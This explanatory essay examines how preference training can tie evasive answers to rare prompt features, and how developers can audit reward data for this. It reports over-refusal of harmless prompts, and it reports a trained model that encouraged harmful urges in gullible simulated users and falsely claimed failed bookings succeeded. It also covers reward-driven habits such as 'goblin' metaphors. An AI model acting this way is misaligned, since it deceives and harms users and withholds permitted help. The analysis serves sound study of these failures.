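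The hot stove effect doesn't explain how a policy reaches a high evasion rate. With only 20 prompts, the few-updates objection still applies to that stage. The initial rise may have to come from many rounds of training, from a reference model that already apologised often in Welsh, or from other prompts. The effect also doesn't operate within a single run of DPO or KTO on stored answers. Denrell and March derived it for learning in general, and its size in language models is an open question.

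### The KL penalty on rare prompts

For the ideal objective, the KL penalty protects rare prompts as much as common ones. The objective is a sum over prompts, $\sum_x D(x)\,J_x$, where $D(x)$ is how often prompt $x$ occurs and $J_x$ is the average reward on that prompt minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. A rare prompt contributes little to the average penalty, but $D(x)$ scales down its reward by the same factor.

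Rearranging the formula for the ideal policy $\pi^*$ gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Substituting this for the reward leaves

$$J_x = \beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Only the last term depends on the policy, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. The frequency $D(x)$ multiplies both the reward and the penalty, so it does not affect where the maximum lies. Kim and colleagues state the same optimum and credit it to earlier work. In the three-answer example with $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy apologises more than 99.9% of the time whether the Welsh prompt makes up a tenth or a millionth of the data.

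The result assumes that training can set the answers to each prompt separately and that it runs until it reaches the optimum. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt. When one change affects both Welsh and English answers, the objective gives the English prompts more weight in both the reward and the penalty. If a kind of prompt is missing from the training data, $D(x)$ is zero and the objective does not limit how the answers to it change.

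The claim does hold for monitoring. Developers often track the average divergence from the reference model, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms). A drift of 20 nats on one prompt in 10,000 adds only 0.002 nats to this average, even though it typically makes the policy's answers hundreds of millions of times more likely than under the reference model. Avoidance requires much less drift. If the policy always apologised to Welsh prompts, at 3.0 nats each as in the kettle example, and one prompt in a thousand was in Welsh, the average would rise by 0.003 nats.

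Looking at each batch separately helps only a little. A batch of 512 prompts has a 5% chance of including a given one-in-10,000 prompt, and a drift of 20 nats on that prompt would raise the batch's average drift by about 0.04 nats. A developer could easily mistake this for noise, and a rule that adjusted $\beta$ to keep the average on target would barely change it. Rarity doesn't change the optimum for a prompt, but someone who watches only the average is much less likely to notice a problem with a rare one.

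### Spread and repair

So far the objection has assumed that Welsh answers change only when a Welsh prompt comes up. Because prompts share parameters, an update on one prompt also affects others. To a first approximation, training on answer $y$ to prompt $x$ changes the log-probability of another answer $y'$ to another prompt $x'$ by

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \;\approx\; \eta\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

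for a plain gradient step of size $\eta$. The product of the two gradients is large when both answers depend on the same parameters in the same way, and close to zero when they have little in common.

Training can therefore change how a model responds to a rare prompt without many updates on that prompt. Suppose each English prompt affects the chance of a Welsh apology by only 1% as much as a Welsh prompt does. If there are 999 English prompts for every Welsh one and they all push the same way, their combined effect is about ten times that of the Welsh prompt. Penalties on a feature this rare may matter less than training on similar or more common prompts. If training on English prompts discourages needless apologies, Welsh apologies should become less common too. If safety training has made refusals more likely across a range of topics, the model may also refuse prompts on a rare topic that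 resembles them, even though nobody penalised an answer about it. This spread to inputs with a related meaning is sometimes called semantic spillover. The "goblin" case in the next section is a reported example of a habit spreading.

The direct evidence from Kim and colleagues is about related answers to the same prompt. They took a single DPO step on one prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. The preferred answer became more likely and the rejected one less likely, while unrelated answers hardly changed. But another answer, similar in meaning to the preferred one, also became noticeably more likely. Their formula doesn't predict this, since under it the probabilities of answers missing from the data stay the same. They attribute the difference to what they call semantic correlation between answers. It is reasonable to expect the same effect between related prompts, but the experiment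 didn't test that.

The evidence is better for transfer between languages, where the effect was beneficial. Dang and colleagues started with Aya 23 8B, which had already learned to follow instructions in 23 languages. They translated about 50,000 English prompts into the other 22 languages, generated two answers to each prompt with different models, and used a reward model to pick the better one. They ran preference training on data in English only, in five languages, or in all 23, and used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the trained models' answers with those of the original.

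The model trained on five languages won up to 54.9% of comparisons in languages missing from the preference data, compared with 46.3% for the model trained only on English. Both were trained on 50,000 prompts. Comparisons could end in a tie, so a model could win less than half of them and still be an improvement. Including all 23 languages raised the average win rate across them from 46.4% to 53.4%, so some data in each language still seemed to help.

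Dang and colleagues tested an online method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which trains on fresh answers from the policy, somewhat as GRPO does. In unseen languages, its win rate was up to 8.3 percentage points higher than DPO's. Training on fresh answers could explain the difference, but RLOO also used a learning rate ten times higher and a KL coefficient 50 times lower, so it could move further from the original model. Both methods were tuned, but the comparison can't separate these explanations.

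Their data bears on accidental conditioning. Outside English, one of the two answers was a machine translation, and the reward model rejected the translation 91% of the time, so the penalised answers in each of these languages had a conspicuous feature in common. The models still improved in those languages, presumably because both answers were in the same language, so the language did not indicate which was better.

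These results make it plausible that training on common languages could repair avoidance in a rare one, but they don't show that it would. Nobody had first taught the model to avoid a language, and the judge compared general quality without measuring refusals. Aya 23 had learned all the "unseen" languages before preference training, and Welsh isn't among its 23 languages. The figures for unseen languages are averages, so they could improve even if answers in one language got worse.

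## What experiments and reported cases show

The most direct test of accidental conditioning would compare two training runs with the same number of penalties, concentrated on prompts with an uncommon feature in one run and spread evenly across prompts in the other. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, so the evidence comes from studies that test some of the links in the causal chain and from companies' reports on their own models.

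### Refusal triggers

Developers often teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on such requests paired with refusals, but those requests also contain harmless words. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked whether models learn to refuse the harmless part as well. One of their examples is a request for help making a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as real customers. The phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video" are harmless, but a refusal follows both in training.

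To isolate the harmless part of each harmful training prompt, the researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in it and then rewrite the prompt around them. A prompt about breaking into a locked filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from a filing cabinet "legally and securely". They then gave each new prompt to GPT-4o and repeated the process if the model didn't answer. They call the resulting prompts refusal triggers. A trigger and its source aren't quite a minimal pair, because the rewrite can add wording such as "legally and securely" that had no counterpart in the original.

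The main test used a version of Llama 3 8B that its publisher had altered to refuse very little. The model refused 3.63% of the triggers at the start and 100% after supervised training on only harmful prompts paired with refusals. Developers normally add ordinary prompts with helpful answers to limit this effect. When the ordinary examples had a weight of 0.8 in training and the refusals 0.2, the model still refused 71.37% of the triggers.

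Xue and colleagues also had GPT-4o paraphrase each trigger at three levels. Level 1 changes the wording but keeps every object and action. Level 2 may drop one object or action, and level 3 may drop any number, so the filing cabinet prompt becomes a question about safely obtaining documents from an office.

| Prompt | Refused before training | After refusals only | After refusals and ordinary examples |
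|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.63% | 100.00% | 71.37% |
| Level 1 | 3.23% | 100.00% | 70.56% |
| Level 2 | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
| Level 3 | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

The third column is hard to interpret, because a model that refuses 96% of even the loosest paraphrases may be refusing nearly everything. The last column is more informative, and it shows that refusals became less common as less of the original prompt remained, but even at level 3 they were more than 20 times as common as before training.

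The results were similar for Llama 2 7B, which the researchers trained on refusals that began with a few words of compliance, so that it would learn to refuse even after starting to help. With ordinary examples mixed in, its refusal rate rose from 22.18% to 66.94% on the triggers and from 3.21% to 31.73% on the level 3 paraphrases. When a version was trained only on such refusals, the harmless questions it refused were closer to the triggers in its internal representations than the questions it answered. This correlation doesn't show that the resemblance caused the refusals.

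In all these runs, the models learned by imitating written refusals, and no rater or reward penalized attempts to answer. The runs are good evidence that models can learn to evade in response to wording that was never the reason for evading, but they don't show that penalties have this effect.

### The same test with reinforcement learning

Another experiment comes closer to testing penalties. Xue and colleagues trained Llama 3 with PPO, a KL penalty and a rule that gave the model's own answers lower scores when they were harmful. By itself, such a rule does not penalize needless refusals.

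The experiments measured over-refusal, or needless refusal, on five sets of harmless prompts. Koala contains everyday requests, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and SQL-1K contains questions about SQL, a database language. JailbreakBench pairs 100 harmful requests with harmless ones in the same format. OR-Bench has 80,000 automatically generated prompts in ten categories that models commonly refuse, and its hard subset contains those that strong models still refuse. SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI contain harmful requests, which a safe model should refuse.

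The table gives the results for Llama 3 with two kinds of helpful examples mixed in. The general examples are about 22,000 items from Alpaca, a standard collection of instructions. The matched examples are 248 prompts built from the refusal triggers and paired with helpful answers. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Prompts | Before | Supervised, general | Supervised, matched | Reinforcement, general | Reinforcement, matched |
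|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala, refused | 5 | 57.22 | 21.11 | 6.67 | 4.44 |
| GSM8K, refused | 0 | 95.75 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| SQL-1K, refused | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| JailbreakBench harmless, refused | 10 | 96 | 56 | 67 | 18 |
| OR-Bench hard, refused | 16.83 | 99.85 | 59.21 | 98.48 | 57.09 |
| SORRY-Bench, not refused | 85.71 | 1.36 | 7.95 | 8.22 | 25.33 |
| HEx-PHI, not refused | 84.55 | 0 | 2.12 | 0.30 | 9.70 |

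After reinforcement learning with the general examples, the model still answered nearly all the everyday requests and every mathematics problem, but it refused two-thirds of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts and nearly all of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Its refusals were concentrated on harmless prompts that look like harmful ones, as the account of accidental conditioning predicts.

Supervised training produced much less selective refusals. The model refused 95.75% of the mathematics problems and 71.37% of the triggers, though these rates are comparable only if both tests used the same weighting. Xue and colleagues point out that words such as "inject" and "drop" can sound dangerous and are ordinary in SQL, but school arithmetic has no obvious equivalent. The supervised model seems to have learned to refuse in general, so the reinforcement learning results are better evidence that a model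 can learn to respond evasively to particular wording.

The 248 matched examples reduced refusals far more than the 22,000 general ones did. In the supervised runs, needless refusals on Koala fell from 57.22% to 21.11%, and those on the mathematics problems almost disappeared. Contrary to the description of these runs, none of the reported refusal rates for either supervised model was below its level before training. The best result, 0% on the mathematics problems for a Qwen2.5 model, only matched that level. Two results from the other kinds of training were below it, including the 4.44% on Koala after reinforcement learning.

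The matched examples also made the model less safe. In the reinforcement-learning runs, the share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests it failed to refuse rose from 8.22% to 25.33%. That is still far below the 85.71% before training, but a developer might reasonably consider it too high.

The examples also had to match the original triggers closely. When supervised training used the level 2 paraphrases instead of the triggers themselves, refusals on Koala went back up to 54.56%, and to 60.34% with level 3. Removing a single object or action from the examples therefore removed most of the benefit. This makes it less likely that common prompts will protect a rare feature just by being numerous. In the earlier example of a reward model with two weights, the 400 English answers kept the model from penalizing Welsh because they contained exactly the same fault.

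These experiments meet three of the four conditions for accidental conditioning fairly well. Refusals were over-represented on the harmless wording, the wording wasn't the reason for them, and the model had seldom refused such prompts before. The experiments didn't test the fourth condition, rarity, and "Can you help me" is a very common phrase. Their refusal counts also relied on finding phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which would miss a long, polite answer that evaded the task.

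### Llama 2 and over-refusal

Users have long complained about over-refusal. Users of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, found that its chat models refused harmless requests containing an alarming word, such as those asking how to kill a computer process. In tests by Xue and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter chat model refused 56% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts before further training.

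Lambert's textbook attributes refusals of harmless prompts to developers designing the training too cautiously, not to RLHF itself. The experiments on refusal triggers partly support this view, since they show that the training method alone doesn't determine how much a model over-refuses. With the same base model and reinforcement-learning method, models refused either 67% or 18% of harmless JailbreakBench prompts, depending on which helpful examples the researchers included.

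However, caution explains only why there were so many refusals in training, not why they spread to harmless uses of the word "kill", which no developer meant to discourage.

How bad the problem appears also depends on the benchmark. The Llama 2 model that refused 56% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts refused only 4.93% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, fewer than the Llama 3 model that had been modified to refuse less. A developer who checked only one of these benchmarks could therefore misjudge the problem.

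The 2026 experiments show that over-refusal is still easy to produce, but they used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, some of which had their ordinary refusals removed first. They don't measure how often current commercial models refuse harmless requests. Because these benchmarks concentrate on topics that sound dangerous, a model could do well on all of them and still refuse any request written in Welsh.

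### A behaviour aimed at 2% of users

Rarity is a factor in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025). Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when a model trains on ratings from users, some of whom reward harmful advice. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they kept the best-rated and worst-rated ones as positive and negative examples, trained the model on them with KTO, and repeated the process with the updated model.

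In one setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist about urges such as using drugs or committing violence. Some users, called "gameable", gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the urge, while the others rated such replies badly. The model also received a note on each user's history, which contained clues about whether the user was gameable.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the rest appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with two nearly identical cases. In both, a user called Mateo writes that he has shouted at his sous chef and snapped at his wife. When a note describes him as independent, the model offers to help him explore the causes of his anger, but when it describes him as gullible, the model blames his staff and family for being weak and tells him to assert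 his dominance.

This experiment is the best available evidence that feedback can tie a behaviour to a rare feature of the prompt, and it used unary feedback, the kind that would most easily produce accidental conditioning. It partly answers the objection that a rare prompt gets too few updates to matter. But gameable users, at 2%, were 20 times as common as the Welsh example's one prompt in a thousand. They may have made up even more of the training data if they gave more extreme ratings, because training used only the best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

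The two kinds of user wanted different replies, so the behaviour wasn't accidental in the sense used here. In follow-up experiments, half of the users were gameable, and the clue to which ones was sometimes an arbitrary trait or a slight difference in the first message. The results suggest that models can learn to use such clues too, although the model sometimes had slightly more trouble telling the groups apart. An arbitrary trait is much like an accidental cue, but it wasn't rare in these experiments, since half of the users shared it.

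Another setting shows how a penalty can produce avoidance. Simulated users asked the model to book something, such as a restaurant table, and the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. They tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model was less likely to report the error honestly. Instead, it sometimes claimed that the booking had succeeded, sometimes tried to talk the user out of booking, and sometimes carried on as if nothing had happened, for example by asking for more details.

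Here the model avoided what users disliked, so this isn't accidental conditioning either. But a further result fits the earlier point that it is hard to predict what will replace a penalised answer. Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The trained model then stopped lying about bookings but learned another form of avoidance, steering users away from making them.

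In the experiment where 2% of users were gameable, the model scored the same on tests of flattery and toxic language before and after training. A test that averages over ordinary prompts can easily miss a behaviour that appears only when the input has a rare feature, and so can an average KL divergence.

All of these users were simulated. Williams and colleagues say the simulated ratings aren't representative of real ones in every setting, but argue that they are plausible for a minority of users. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what training can do with such ratings than of how often real users give them.

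### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented case in a commercial product involves a reward instead of a penalty. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

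The source became clearer with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average of all other responses. The instructions for Nerdy were to use playful language, which explains part of the difference.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to audit the rewards. For each training task, Codex compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that didn't. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Because each comparison was within a single task, the result can't be due to some tasks both prompting more mentions of goblins and earning higher scores.

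The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, although training applied the reward only when the prompt included it. As the creatures became more common with the personality, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. The absolute increases can still differ widely. If one rate starts at 78 times the other and both double, the higher rate rises by 78 times as much and is still 78 times as high.

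Later training could reinforce the habit. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the data for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI also found similar habits with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data. Because GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, the company also added an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of the creatures.

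The case is strong evidence that a reward signal can favour an incidental feature that nobody meant to encourage, and that the resulting habit can appear in a widely used product. It also supports the claim that a habit can spread beyond the condition in which training produced it, although OpenAI doesn't report repeating the training without the reward to confirm the cause.

The goblin case is limited evidence about learned avoidance. Rewarding answers that mention goblins makes such answers more likely, but penalising answers doesn't by itself determine what replaces them. The goblins were also an incidental feature of the answers, whereas accidental conditioning concerns a feature of the prompt.

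### An answer that earned the wrong reward

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in 2026, describes a more puzzling case called "answer thrashing", in which the model's written reasoning during training switches back and forth between two answers. In the example, the model has to find the area of a triangle. It repeatedly works out that the area is 24, writes 48, corrects itself and writes 48 again, at one point writing that a demon must have possessed it.

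Anthropic connects the thrashing with a wrongly rewarded answer. The training data gave 48 as the correct answer, so the model had received a higher reward for 48 than for 24. The company says it often saw thrashing on problems with a wrong answer key, but gives no figure. Its researchers traced the written "48" to an internal feature already active while the model read the problem, which suggests that the model had memorised the answer.

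The example suggests that an error in the reward for a single problem can have a lasting effect on how a model responds to that problem. This is some evidence against the claim that rare prompts have little effect, but training may have used the problem many times. The model also kept attempting the problem rather than avoiding it, and the error made it favour one particular answer.

Thrashing may sometimes end in evasion. *Answer Thrashing*, a third-party summary of the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model usually recovered but occasionally returned an empty answer. An empty answer would count as evasive, but these cases are reported second-hand and are weak evidence of a general tendency.

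Anthropic found that internal features associated with panic and frustration were active during some episodes of thrashing. The panic feature was also active in many long pieces of reasoning that showed no distress. These findings are relevant to whether the model has something like emotions, which is a separate question from how a reward changes its answers.

Another finding in the same system card looks more like learned avoidance. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes avoided tasks that required a lot of counting by hand or similar repetitive work, a behavior Anthropic calls "aversion to tedium". Penalties could have caused this, since long counts often go wrong and a wrong total would normally score badly. But the model may also have picked up the habit from the writing of people who complain about tedious work. Anthropic gives no cause, so the finding is only a reason to check how such tasks scored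 in training.

### The story about Croatian

Ciklopea repeats a story that a GPT model stopped speaking Croatian because Croatian users had voted down too many of its answers. Of the reported cases, this one has the weakest evidence but best fits the definition of accidental conditioning. Croatian is uncommon in the data, the penalties came from ratings, and nobody wanted the model to stop using the language. The case would fit almost exactly if the model had answered well in Croatian before.

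The post by Ciklopea, a translation company, attributes the story to "the AI community" without naming a person, a model or a date. It's unclear where the story began, and it should count as an unconfirmed anecdote until someone produces a first-hand account.

Parts of this account are plausible. OpenAI has confirmed that it has used ratings from ChatGPT users as a reward signal. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which he calls unusual but possible. He also thinks people mostly press thumbs-down in frustration.

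A reward model trained on thumbs-up ratings of single answers could learn to score one language lower than another overall, which it couldn't learn from comparisons between two answers in the same language. Suppose English answers get a thumbs-up 70% of the time and Croatian answers 40%. Croatian prompts nearly always have Croatian answers, so it is hard to separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the answer's. If the model splits the difference evenly, each accounts for 15 percentage points.

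GRPO's baseline would remove the prompt's effect on the score but not the answer's. An English answer to a Croatian prompt would score 0.15 higher than an equally good Croatian one. In a group of seven such Croatian answers and one in English, the English answer would get an advantage of +2.65, so training would push the model towards English.

The argument depends on at least two things that the story doesn't establish. First, the policy would already have to answer some Croatian prompts in English, or there would be nothing to reinforce. Second, the reward model's training data would have to contain few such answers. If there had been many, Croatian users would probably have voted them down too, and the reward model could have learned that these users wanted answers in Croatian.

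Croatian users may also have had good reasons to complain. Ciklopea describes models that mix Croatian with Serbian, and gives an example of a Croatian sentence with one word in Cyrillic script. If users were objecting to bad Croatian like this, the model might have learned to produce less Croatian of any kind.

Even if the model did stop answering in Croatian, something other than ratings might have caused it, such as a change to its hidden instructions or to the software that chose which model answered. To check the story, OpenAI would need to compare how often the model answered Croatian prompts in Croatian before and after the update, and compare the ratings for those answers with the ratings for answers in other languages. Neither of its statements on the April 2025 update includes these figures.

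## How to find the pattern in reward data

A developer with access to the reward data can compare ratings for every language, name and topic in it, not only for Croatian, in six steps:

1. List features of the prompts, such as words, languages, topics, the source of each prompt and the person who rated the answers.
2. Count the samples with each feature, and how many of them raters penalised.
3. Work out how likely a count that high would be at the overall penalty rate.
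4. Correct for the number of features tested.
5. Repeat the test for the surviving features on new data.
6. Change each remaining feature while keeping everything else fixed, and see whether the scores change.

### Testing one feature at a time

The feature-by-feature test comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should predict the right label by itself. "Amazing" is common in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader doesn't decide from that word alone. For each word, they compare $\hat p$, the share of its examples that have a certain label, with $p_0$, the share expected if the word made no difference:

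$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the word occurs. For reward data, the label is "penalised" and $p_0$ is the overall penalty rate. Earlier researchers ranked words by $\hat p$ alone, which puts words that occur only once at the top, so they had to choose an arbitrary minimum count. The $z$ score accounts for $n$.

Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They found many more words suspiciously associated with a label than the earlier method would have, including ordinary ones such as "to" and "near". To see whether models had learned these associations, they gave a trained model single words. It assigned a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the 50 words with the highest $z$ scores than for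 the 50 with the lowest. For a model trained on a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2 points. Single words are unnatural inputs, so the effect in full sentences could differ.

The $z$ score also relies on an approximation that fails for rare features. Suppose raters penalise 30% of all samples, but 10 of the 12 that mention the name Siôn. The $z$ score is 4.03, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.00003. The exact binomial calculation gives

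$$P(X \ge 10) = \sum_{k=10}^{12}\binom{12}{k}\,0.3^{k}\,0.7^{12-k} \approx 0.0002$$

which is about seven times as high. For features this rare, it makes sense to use the exact test.

### Correcting for thousands of tests

A probability of 0.0002 would be strong evidence if the developer had tested only Siôn. But suppose the data contain 50,000 features that occur 12 times each, and none of them is related to penalties.

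| Penalties in 12 samples | Chance of at least this many | Expected false alarms in 50,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0095 | 474 |
| 9 | 0.0017 | 85 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 10 |
| 11 | 0.000015 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 0.0000005 | 0.03 |

About ten features would look at least as suspicious as Siôn by chance alone.

The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which Gardner and colleagues use. It divides the usual threshold by the number of tests, so 0.05 becomes 0.000001, and a feature passes only with 12 penalties out of 12. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%.

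The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the features it flags. The developer sorts the probabilities from lowest to highest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th probability is at most $0.05\,k/50{,}000$. The first $k$ features pass. Siôn would pass if at least 207 features had probabilities as low as its own. Chance would explain about ten of those 207, or 5%.

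Neither correction helps if the 12 judgements aren't independent. In the earlier example of strict and lenient raters, half the raters penalised 50% of samples and the other half 10%. If one rater had judged all 12 samples, the chance of ten or more penalties would be about 0.01, and 50,000 such tests would produce about 480 false alarms. A developer should check how many people and prompts contributed to each count. If one person supplied most of the ratings, it is fairer to compare the count with that person's penalty rate on other prompts.

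### Checking the survivors

A feature can be strongly associated with a label without affecting the trained model. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this with text classifiers in *UNMASK*. They had a language model propose patterns in a dataset without seeing the labels and write each one as a line of code that could be run on every example. They merged patterns that had similar descriptions and matched mostly the same examples. They then used Fisher's exact test to compare the labels of examples with and without each remaining pattern, applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and repeated the test on held-out data.

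For the causal check, GPT-4o edited each pattern out of examples while trying to preserve their meaning, and a second model reviewed the edits. Ten patterns had passed the statistical tests on MNLI, another set of sentence pairs. Removing each pattern changed BERT's predictions for nine of the ten and RoBERTa's for six, although both classifiers had trained on the same data.

One pattern had an odds ratio of 10 but affected neither classifier. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent, and for Siôn it would be about 12. In two sets of reviews, none of the 13 patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava could test affected BERT. These are small classifiers, and the edits sometimes removed several patterns at once, which can exaggerate the effect of each. Even so, the results are good evidence that a statistical test alone isn't enough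 to show that a pattern affects a model.

For accidental conditioning, the developer has to check both the raters and the reward model. If raters penalise the same answers just as often after the developer changes "Siôn" to "Simon" throughout, the name wasn't the reason for the penalties. If the reward model's scores nevertheless change with the name, the model has learned something the raters didn't intend. A language is harder to test this way because raters can always see which language they are reading.

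### What comparisons can and can't show

Counting penalties by prompt feature works for thumbs ratings but not for comparisons, because in comparisons raters reject half of the answers to every prompt. Any penalty that applies equally to both answers also cancels out in the Bradley–Terry loss.

With comparison data, a developer can instead count the pairs in which one answer attempts the task and the other evades it. If evasive answers win 30% of these pairs overall but 10 of the 12 on Welsh prompts, the probability of at least 10 wins at the overall rate is again 0.0002.

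This count is useful for thumbs ratings as well, because a low average score doesn't by itself lead to avoidance. Here are invented scores for two kinds of prompt, where nine answers in ten attempt the task:

| Prompts | Attempts | Evasive answers | Average | Evasive minus attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax law | −0.9 | −1.5 | −0.96 | −0.6 |
| Welsh | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.22 | +0.2 |

Prompts about tax law have a much lower average score than prompts in Welsh, but training would discourage evasive answers about tax law and encourage them in Welsh. A developer who investigates only the prompts with the lowest average scores could therefore miss the ones where avoidance is most likely.

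### Scoring minimal pairs

If the data contain no evasive answers to Welsh prompts, a developer can write some and score them with the reward model. The same approach works with minimal pairs. In this invented example, the reward model scores a good thank-you note and an apology for each of two names:

| Name in the prompt | Note | Apology | Apology minus note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 2.0 | 0.3 | −1.7 |
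| Siôn | 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The apology gains 1.4 points relative to the note when the name is Siôn. Subtracting within each row removes any bonus or penalty that applies to the whole prompt. OpenAI's comparison of answers with and without "goblin" did the same for each task. The apology still scores lower than this note, so training wouldn't favour it here, but it might score higher than a clumsier note.

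Whether 1.4 points is a large difference depends on the reward model. Christian and colleagues report the variance of the scores that ten models gave to single tokens, and the corresponding standard deviations range from about 0.03 or less to 3.5. A developer should therefore average the difference over many names and tasks and compare it with the usual spread of that model's scores.

Trusting a plausible explanation of a score without testing it is also risky. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models explain why a reward model preferred one answer to another. They then added the supposedly rewarded behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. For GPT-4o's explanations, both scores moved as predicted only 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. They also trained smaller models to give explanations that pass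 this test, which raised the rate to between 38% and 48%. Clumsy edits may have caused some of the failures, but developers should expect many plausible explanations to be wrong.

### Searching the whole vocabulary

Minimal pairs test only features that the developer has already thought of. A developer can search more widely by scoring every token as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever. Christian and colleagues found low scores for minority groups this way. They tested ten reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty on a public leaderboard. The models were built on Llama 3 and Gemma 2, which have vocabularies of about 128,000 and 256,000 tokens.

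Even two models from the same developer produced very different lists. The one that put "freedom" first gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of code. The other, smaller model gave high scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest scores mostly to violent crimes and slurs. On the list that website visitors had ranked, the average rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.55 between pairs of reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors. A developer therefore needs to search the reward model in use.

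Christian and colleagues also asked for the greatest and the worst thing ever. A good answer to one question should usually be a bad answer to the other, so a word that scores very low on both may be penalized for reasons that have little to do with the question. Code fragments scored very low on both, as one would expect. But when the researchers searched for low-scoring answers of several tokens, they also found "Jews" among the lowest-scoring answers to both questions.

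Some tokens scored well on both questions, including "depends", which Christian and colleagues describe as non-committal, and "impossible", which they describe as a refusal. Longer answers also scored well when they stressed how subjective the question was, especially when it asked for the worst thing ever. This suggests that some reward models favour evasive answers to unpleasant questions, although "it depends" is a fair reply to a question like this.

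The search scores one-word answers, which are unlike most of what a policy writes, and it varies the answer rather than the prompt. To vary the prompt instead, a developer could put each token into "Write a thank-you note to ___" and compare the scores of the same note and the same apology each time. This would take 256,000 scores for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Most tokens aren't names, so the results would only suggest which minimal pairs to test next.

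### Discovering features automatically

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding patterns in comparison data without listing features first. The method turns both answers in a pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. GPT-5 writes a description of each feature from five examples, and another model checks the description on 300 more. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

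Across seven datasets, these features predicted raters' choices with an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the same data scored 0.766, so the features captured about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. In one dataset where raters had explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random.

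Raters' attitudes to refusals varied between datasets. In LMArena, where members of the public compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Paid raters in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data preferred refusals of violent or illegal requests, and complying with these requests lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a new reward model. Safety accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. This is good evidence that the pairs found using the feature had affected the reward model.

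Another finding from Movva and colleagues resembles accidental conditioning, except that the feature is in the answer. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. In the examples they read, sustainability wasn't relevant to the question. The raters don't seem to have been hostile to the subject, since 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model might learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

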